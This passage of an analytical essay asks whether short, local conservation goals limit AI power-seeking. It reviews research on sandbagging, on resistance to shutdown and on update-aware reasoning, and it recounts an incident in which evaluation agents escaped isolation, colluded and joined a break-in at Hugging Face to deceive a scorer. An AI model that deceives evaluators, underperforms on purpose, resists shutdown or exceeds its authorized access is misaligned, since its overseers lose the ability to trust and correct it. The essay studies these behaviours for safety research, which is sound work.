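Tasks can also include measures against leakage. The Gola Rainforest Project in Sierra Leone helps nearby farmers grow more cocoa and staple crops, which reduces the pressure to clear forest elsewhere. Balmford and colleagues also suggest restoring places that now produce little, such as abandoned fish and shrimp farms on land cleared of mangroves. An AI could do much of this locally, but people would have to consider other regions when choosing the sites.

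Like the AI hired season by season, a system that values future contracts may still try to influence whether its contract is renewed. Giving the next task to a different system would weaken this incentive if the AI cared only about its own results. But if training had given it a lasting goal for the wetland, replacing it could give it more reason to resist.

### Poor indicators and unreliable successors

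An AI with a bounded task has no reason to protect anything its indicators leave out. An AI rewarded for the area it protected might choose remote land that nobody wanted to develop. A better indicator would compare forest loss on protected land with loss on similar unprotected land. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* uses this method and finds that strict protection reduced forest loss by 25 per cent. But this comparison would miss damage that moved abroad. *A framework for unit-level biodiversity credit integrity and market-level governance* describes leakage through markets as almost impossible to measure reliably.

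Warning signs can also be absent, misleading or hard to detect. Fang and colleagues note that a sudden shock, or very rapid change, can push a system over a threshold without the usual sign of slower recovery from disturbances. When two systems are linked, the signs may appear in one that is still far from its own threshold. Many detection methods need long, continuous records, which are often missing for oceans. Satellite images can help, because some signs appear in the spatial pattern of an ecosystem and can be detected from only one or a few images.

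Another drawback of short tasks is that long-term protection depends on whoever sets the next one. Suppose a conservation programme has to be renewed every five years, and each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of success. The chance that all 20 renewals in a century succeed is 36 per cent. Raising the chance of each renewal to 99 per cent would increase this to 82 per cent. An AI with a hundred-year goal would have a reason to keep the programme going, but also to resist people who wanted to end it.

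An election can bring in a government that changes the next year's target, however successful the last target was. In October 2026, Brazil was about to hold a presidential run-off, and Mongabay's *Deforestation in Brazil's Amazon and Cerrado savanna at lowest rate ever recorded* (2026) described Amazon deforestation as at stake in the election. A changed target matters less when a later government can repair the damage, for example by clearing weeds that grew back during a gap in funding, but restoring the budget cannot bring back an extinct species.

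### Which aims divide well

An aim is easier to divide into short, local tasks when people can see each task's results soon, correct mistakes later and trace damage that moves elsewhere. It also helps if the overall result is the sum of the separate tasks' results.

| Aim | How well it divides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear an invasive plant | Well | Results appear quickly, and workers can remove missed plants later |
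| Restore mangroves on abandoned fish farms | Well | The work displaces little food production |
| Limit carbon emissions | Well by period, less well by country | The total matters most, but factories can move abroad |
| Reduce forest clearing | Well by year, less well by place | Satellites reveal clearing each year, but demand can shift elsewhere |
| Maintain a fish stock | Partly | People can set yearly quotas, but overfishing may take decades to cause a collapse |
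| Keep a river delta supplied with sediment | Well by year, badly by place | The damage depends on the combined effect of many dams |
| Prevent the collapse of an ice sheet | Badly | The threshold is uncertain, and the damage may appear too late to reverse |
| Prevent every extinction | Badly | One failure is permanent, and success elsewhere cannot make up for it |

Goal B, keeping one wetland's species for a century, divides fairly well into short, local tasks when the threats are local, such as weeds or polluted water, but badly when the main threat is a warming climate, which no task at the wetland can stop. Goal D, keeping global biodiversity stable indefinitely, includes aims from throughout the table.

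Much of the practical work of protecting even an ice sheet can be divided into short tasks, such as replacing one coal plant at a time. It is harder to choose a limit on total emissions that will still be safe in several centuries. People can ask an AI for forecasts without giving it the goal of keeping the ice sheet stable, but they will have to judge those forecasts long before anyone can check them against what happens.

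## What AI systems have shown so far

Existing AI systems provide only partial evidence about how a goal's scope and time horizon affect power-seeking. Researchers have trained agents on environmental goals as broad and long-term as goal D, but have given them no way to gain power. Other agents have had opportunities to gain power while pursuing goals unrelated to nature.

### Agents trained on planetary and conservation goals

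In an early case from climate research, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) trained agents to keep two simplified models of the world within environmental and economic limits (*Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*). The simpler model tracks the excess carbon in the atmosphere, the world's economic output and its knowledge of renewable energy. The agent had to keep excess carbon below 345 billion tonnes and output above $40 trillion a year. At each step it could halve the economy's basic growth rate, support renewable energy through taxes and subsidies, do both or do neither. The second model has seven variables, including population and temperature, and adds nature protection as a policy option.

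The agents' discount factor was 0.96, which gives an effective horizon of 25 steps, though a training episode in the second model could cover 500 years. At first, agents in that model often did nothing between years 20 and 60 and broke the carbon limit after year 100. After many more episodes, they learned to act decades before the benefit appeared. In the simpler model, agents stayed within the limits in ways that an earlier study had judged impossible.

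Strnad and colleagues tried two rewards. One gave the agent 1 point for every step the world stayed within the limits, and the other gave more points the further the world was from the limits. In the simpler model, agents with the second reward always reached a region called the *shelter*, where the world stays within the limits even if management stops. Agents with the first reward sometimes ended up in the *backwaters*, where the world can never reach the shelter and stays within the limits only with permanent management.

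The difference affects how much an agent would lose by being switched off. Suppose the agent faced a 2 per cent risk of shutdown each year and had no successor. If the world left the limits as soon as management stopped in the backwaters, the agent would expect to lose 57.5 of the next 100 years there, compared with none in the shelter. The first reward is the same in both regions as long as the agent keeps running, so it gives the agent no reason to make itself unnecessary. An agent that took the risk of shutdown into account would have such a reason, because reaching the shelter would protect its goal just as effectively as preventing the shutdown.

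CAPTAIN, a conservation planner, has the narrower job of choosing which parts of a map to protect, and in what order, within a fixed budget. Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version in *Beyond Expected Value*, using data on 583 marine species around New Zealand. The agent could protect 17,000 map cells in total. The new version scores each choice by comparing the ecological value of the chosen cells with the average value of the cells still available, so choosing at random scores about zero.

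The number of species in the two highest risk categories fell sharply in the simulation. The table compares CAPTAIN's original training method, which favours random variations that score well over a whole episode, with a newer method that credits individual decisions.

| Training method | Cells chosen per step | Steps | Species endangered | Species critically endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 12 | 60 |
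| Original | 1,000 | 17 | 4 | 5 |
| Original | 50 | 340 | 0 | 5 |
| New | 50 | 340 | 0 | 6 |

Most of the improvement over the original system came from making smaller decisions. The new method's main advantage was that training took about a third as long. Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of one species mean little. The number of steps doesn't measure how far ahead the goal extends. Going from 17 steps to 340 only divided the same budget more finely, and Quintero Ossa and colleagues point out that an episode has no fixed length in years.

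None of these agents could have sought power. The agents in the climate models controlled the world's taxes from the start and had no action that would extend that control. CAPTAIN couldn't enlarge its budget, lobby a fisheries ministry or prevent an episode from ending. Their behaviour is therefore compatible with all four views of the incentive. It does show that an AI can help plan for very large goals while people decide what to do with the plan. Quintero Ossa and colleagues say that turning CAPTAIN's recommendations into protected areas would involve legal and political processes that the model leaves out. An AI could gain influence through those processes if people let it handle them.

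### Bounded targets over long runs

Keeping a fish stock within a range is a bounded goal, and so is keeping a simulated quantity close to a target. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep simulated quantities close to a target for 100 steps. They ran each test ten times.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
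|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one quantity near a set level despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Do the same for two independent quantities | Both often pushed one far above its target and neglected the other |
| Renewable food | Harvest food without harming its regrowth | One model took too much and the other too little, but neither used up the food |
| Two harvests | Divide 10 units of effort between two goals, each with diminishing returns | Both often put everything into one goal, though less often after a hint to balance them |

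In one run of the two-target test, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added to one quantity at almost every step, from 15 units to 20 to 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target. Random changes of only a few units per step don't explain the excess. At each step, the model received a reward that fell as the quantity moved away from its target.

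These failures resemble the behaviour that a cap should prevent, but they probably had a different cause. GPT-4o mini's additions were not instrumental, since they made its results worse by the measure it was given. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that a model may increasingly copy its own recent actions. Their tests therefore support a practical warning about capped goals, similar to the one from Metoyer's grid-world agents, but provide little evidence about whether a cap removes the incentive to seek power.

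Failures often began after a period of success, and the models seldom recovered. In another two-target run, the model stayed close to both targets for about 40 steps before it began to overshoot, so a 30-step test would have missed the failure. An AI managing a fishery could pass its first few annual reviews and fail later, even if its instructions never changed. Larger and newer models may do better, but the paper gives examples of failures instead of total scores, so it provides no failure rate to compare them with.

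### Long-term goals in instructions

Researchers can give a language model a new goal in one sentence, so it should be easy to compare short-term goals with long-term ones. So far, though, they have mostly changed other features of the instructions.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on a test to keep abilities that could help with a long-term goal. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour. GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The goals in its instructions also significantly influenced its behaviour, particularly when the instructions said it had only one goal.

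An instruction such as "Keep the wetland's species for 100 years; nothing else matters" gives an AI a longer goal than "clear the weeds this season", but it also tells the AI to ignore the neighbours, the law and its operators. If the first instruction led to more deception, the cause could be the longer time horizon or the phrase "nothing else matters". On Thorstad's account of why agents rarely pursue power no matter what else they must give up, the phrase would matter more, because it removes the other aims that normally hold an agent back.

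*SchemeArena* (2026) offers a more controlled design. It varies four features of a scenario separately:

- whether the agent has a long-term goal beyond its immediate task
- whether it is under pressure to put that goal first, for example because its operators will replace it if it makes no progress
- how much strategic advice it receives
- whether a monitor sees its actions, its actions and reasoning, or neither.

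The first feature comes closest to testing goal horizon, but it compares an agent that has an extra goal with one that does not. A test of horizon alone would give every agent the same goal and change only the goal's end date.

A model has a goal horizon only if its choices are consistent with one another. If it preferred a healthy wetland next year in one conversation and next century in another, for no reason, no discount factor would describe its preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested how well a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a single value, describes language models' preferences, and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. This makes it more reasonable to speak of a model's goals, though a model with coherent preferences could still care only about today.

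### A bounded evaluation that spread

The best-documented case of AI agents gaining unauthorized access began with short tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI gave agents a set of cybersecurity problems, each with a limited budget and a score at the end. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

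METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and less to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that some agents joined the attack to obtain shared infrastructure or credentials. Control over the score is an instrumental goal, and so are resources that would help to get it.

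No agent needed a goal lasting centuries to have these reasons. Many runs lasted several days, and the break-in started within three days of the first message on the agents' main message board. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the evaluation. This removes most of the protection that a short deadline normally provides. In the break-even formula, T > mn/(m − 1), a short goal is safe because time spent gaining power is time taken from useful work. If ordinary work achieves nothing, that time has no cost. The multiplier m is then effectively infinite, and the condition becomes

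T > n.

The agent has reason to seek any power it can get before the deadline if that power makes success possible. An environmental task could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an AI has until 30 September to rid a wetland of every living seed of an invasive plant, and the mud holds thousands of dormant seeds. The AI cannot earn a passing score by pulling up plants, but it might by influencing the inspection. The designers could weaken this incentive by giving the AI credit for reporting that the target cannot be met.

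METR found that most agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. Of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

Some agents also helped the rest by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, or by ending their runs early to provide information about the scorer. The agents that organised this work often recruited others that had little budget left. An agent that valued only its own score would have had little reason to agree. If it valued the group's success, it would have had less reason to keep itself running, since others would carry on the work. Similarly, an AI protecting a wetland has less reason to resist shutdown if it expects a good successor. METR's explanation is that the agents thought the group's research would be broadly useful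 and were generally inclined to help their peers.

The incident counts against the claim that short tasks are safe. It supports a narrower claim, that a deadline protects people only if an agent can do the task honestly and cannot gain much power in the time available. The limits on the agents' reach also failed, which is a separate problem from the length of their goals. These agents were working on hacking tasks, and most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model known for its persistence, so the incident does not show that an AI clearing weeds is about as likely to behave this way. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, and the incident provides no comparison with agents that had longer or wider goals.

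### Reasoning beyond the episode

If goals learned on short tasks can extend beyond an episode, some models might show signs of this in their reasoning. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe one such sign in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading records of ordinary tests of the language model GLM-5.3 at Apollo Research, they noticed that it occasionally considered how its actions would affect later models. For instance, it reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make it more likely in future. Nobody had prompted it to consider these effects, and the tests did not mention training.

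Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. They consider it a warning sign because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those goals from training. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about how to earn reward during training.

If they are right, the reasoning may have begun as a means to a short-term end. A model can think about later models without valuing them, just as a student can think about what examiners will do with an essay while caring only about the mark. A model would show a long goal horizon more clearly if it repeatedly gave up reward in the current episode to influence what happened afterwards.

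For goal A, the observation means that ending every training episode on 30 September does not stop an AI from reasoning about October. Højmark and Newman recommend looking for update-aware reasoning throughout training, because checking only the finished model could be too late.

### Task horizon and goal horizon

The task horizons that METR measures were still growing quickly in November 2026. Because a task horizon measures ability, this growth doesn't show that AI systems have come to care about a more distant future.

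*CEO-Bench* (2026) shows the difference between an AI agent's goal horizon and its performance. Agents run a simulated company for 500 days and try to end with as much cash as possible. When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, the agents still had difficulty running the company, and none of the models tested ended with more cash than it started with. When the goal stayed the same but the models were connected to different software for taking actions, they took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less.

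Newer models may well run the company profitably. That would show greater ability, but their goal would still end on day 50 or day 500, depending on their instructions. The test also can't show whether a model would seek money as a means to another goal, because making money is the goal itself. A simulated wetland trust would be more informative, because a trust that gathered more cash than its wetlands needed would be doing so for some other reason.

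A more capable AI can usually gain power faster, so it may have a reason to build capacity even when a weaker AI with the same goal would not. As AI systems become able to complete longer tasks, there is reason to check again whether old deadlines are still short enough to limit the incentive to seek power.

Training could also link an AI's task horizon to its goal horizon. An AI that learns to complete month-long projects needs some way to connect its early actions with results weeks later. Its trainers might reward those results, which gives the AI practice in pursuing distant outcomes, or they might have people approve each step. Depending on the method, two systems with the same task horizon could have very different goal horizons.

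### An experiment with all four goals

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would distinguish between the four views. Researchers would put the same agent in the same environment, change only the scope and time horizon of its goal, and offer it a way to gain resources or avoid shutdown that requires giving something up.

The environment could be a simulated world with 100 wetlands, lasting 100 years. Every agent would be able to act anywhere in it, even if it were responsible for only one wetland. To make the comparison fair, the agent's task under all four goals would be to keep wetlands healthy. Goal A would cover one wetland for one year, B one wetland for 100 years, C all the wetlands for one year, and D all the wetlands for 100 years.

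One unit is the value of keeping one wetland healthy for one year. In one test, the agent could acquire an asset, such as a seat on a water board, that adds 0.05 to the protection of each wetland every year. In another, it could remove a 2 per cent yearly risk of shutdown. The researchers would increase the number of units the agent had to give up in return until it refused. The table shows the most units worth giving up for an agent that cares only about wetland health and does not discount the future.

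| Goal | Asset available at once | Asset available after two years | No shutdown risk, if nobody would replace the agent | No shutdown risk, if an equally good successor would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** One wetland, one year | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| **B.** One wetland, 100 years | 5 | 4.9 | 57.5 | 0 |
| **C.** 100 wetlands, one year | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **D.** 100 wetlands, 100 years | 500 | 490 | 5,750 | 0 |

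Space and time have the same effect in the first column, where the value is 5 under both B and C, but different effects in the next two. A two-year delay makes the asset worthless for both one-year goals, however many wetlands they cover. Removing the risk of shutdown is worth almost 30 times as much under B as under C, because an early shutdown under B loses all the years that would have followed. An agent that gave something up to avoid shutdown, even when an equally good successor would replace it, would be placing some value on its own survival or control.

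These prices follow from arithmetic, so an agent trained perfectly on each goal would reproduce them. The experiment would be more informative with systems whose behaviour arithmetic alone can't predict, such as a language model that is given the goal as an instruction and also has other values, or an agent trained only on goal A whose simulation then continues into a second year that its trainers never mentioned.

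| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wider and longer goals strengthen the incentive | Agents pay more under B and C than under A, and most under D |
| Narrowing removes most of it | Agents with goal A pay almost nothing, even when power is available at once |
| Narrowing leaves much of it | Agents with goal A still pay a substantial price when power is quick to get or the target is hard to reach, or keep protecting their position after the year ends |
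| No such incentive has been shown | Prices do not rise consistently with the size of the goal, or agents refuse harmful ways of gaining power under every goal |

The first two views could both be right, since agents might give up a great deal to gain power under D and nothing under A. The fourth view is a judgement about existing arguments and makes no firm prediction, but a clear rise in what agents would do to gain harmful power would count heavily against it.

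To test that, the researchers would need two versions of each option, one in which the agent buys the asset from a willing seller and one in which it gets the same asset by deceiving the water board. The difference between what it would give up in each version would measure its reluctance to deceive. If that difference stayed at 5 units for every goal, planetary goals would outweigh it, as in Carlsmith's framework when an aversion is fixed and the stakes grow. If the agent refused to deceive anyone even for the 500 units at stake under D, its reluctance would have either grown with the stakes or worked as an absolute rule.

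Existing tests suggest how to score the results. *SurvAIval* (2026) defines self-preservation by what an agent does to prevent, delay or reverse its shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and makes no claim about the agent's intent. It also grades severity from 0 to 3, which would separate an agent that asked for more time from one that disabled its off switch.

A result of zero would mean little if the test could not detect power-seeking. *SysAdmin* (2026), which measures power-seeking in leading models, checks its test by instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power and confirming that it does. The wetland experiment would need the same check. Its instructions should also be equally forceful for all four goals, and some versions of goal A should be impossible to achieve honestly, as many of the tasks were in the Hugging Face incident.

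Detecting rare behaviour would require many runs. If an agent deceived the water board in 5 per cent of runs, ten runs would include no cases of it 60 per cent of the time. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 5 per cent rate under goal D from a 1 per cent rate under goal A would take almost 300 runs of each. Models that recognise a test may also behave better than they would elsewhere, so researchers would have to make the simulated water board convincing.
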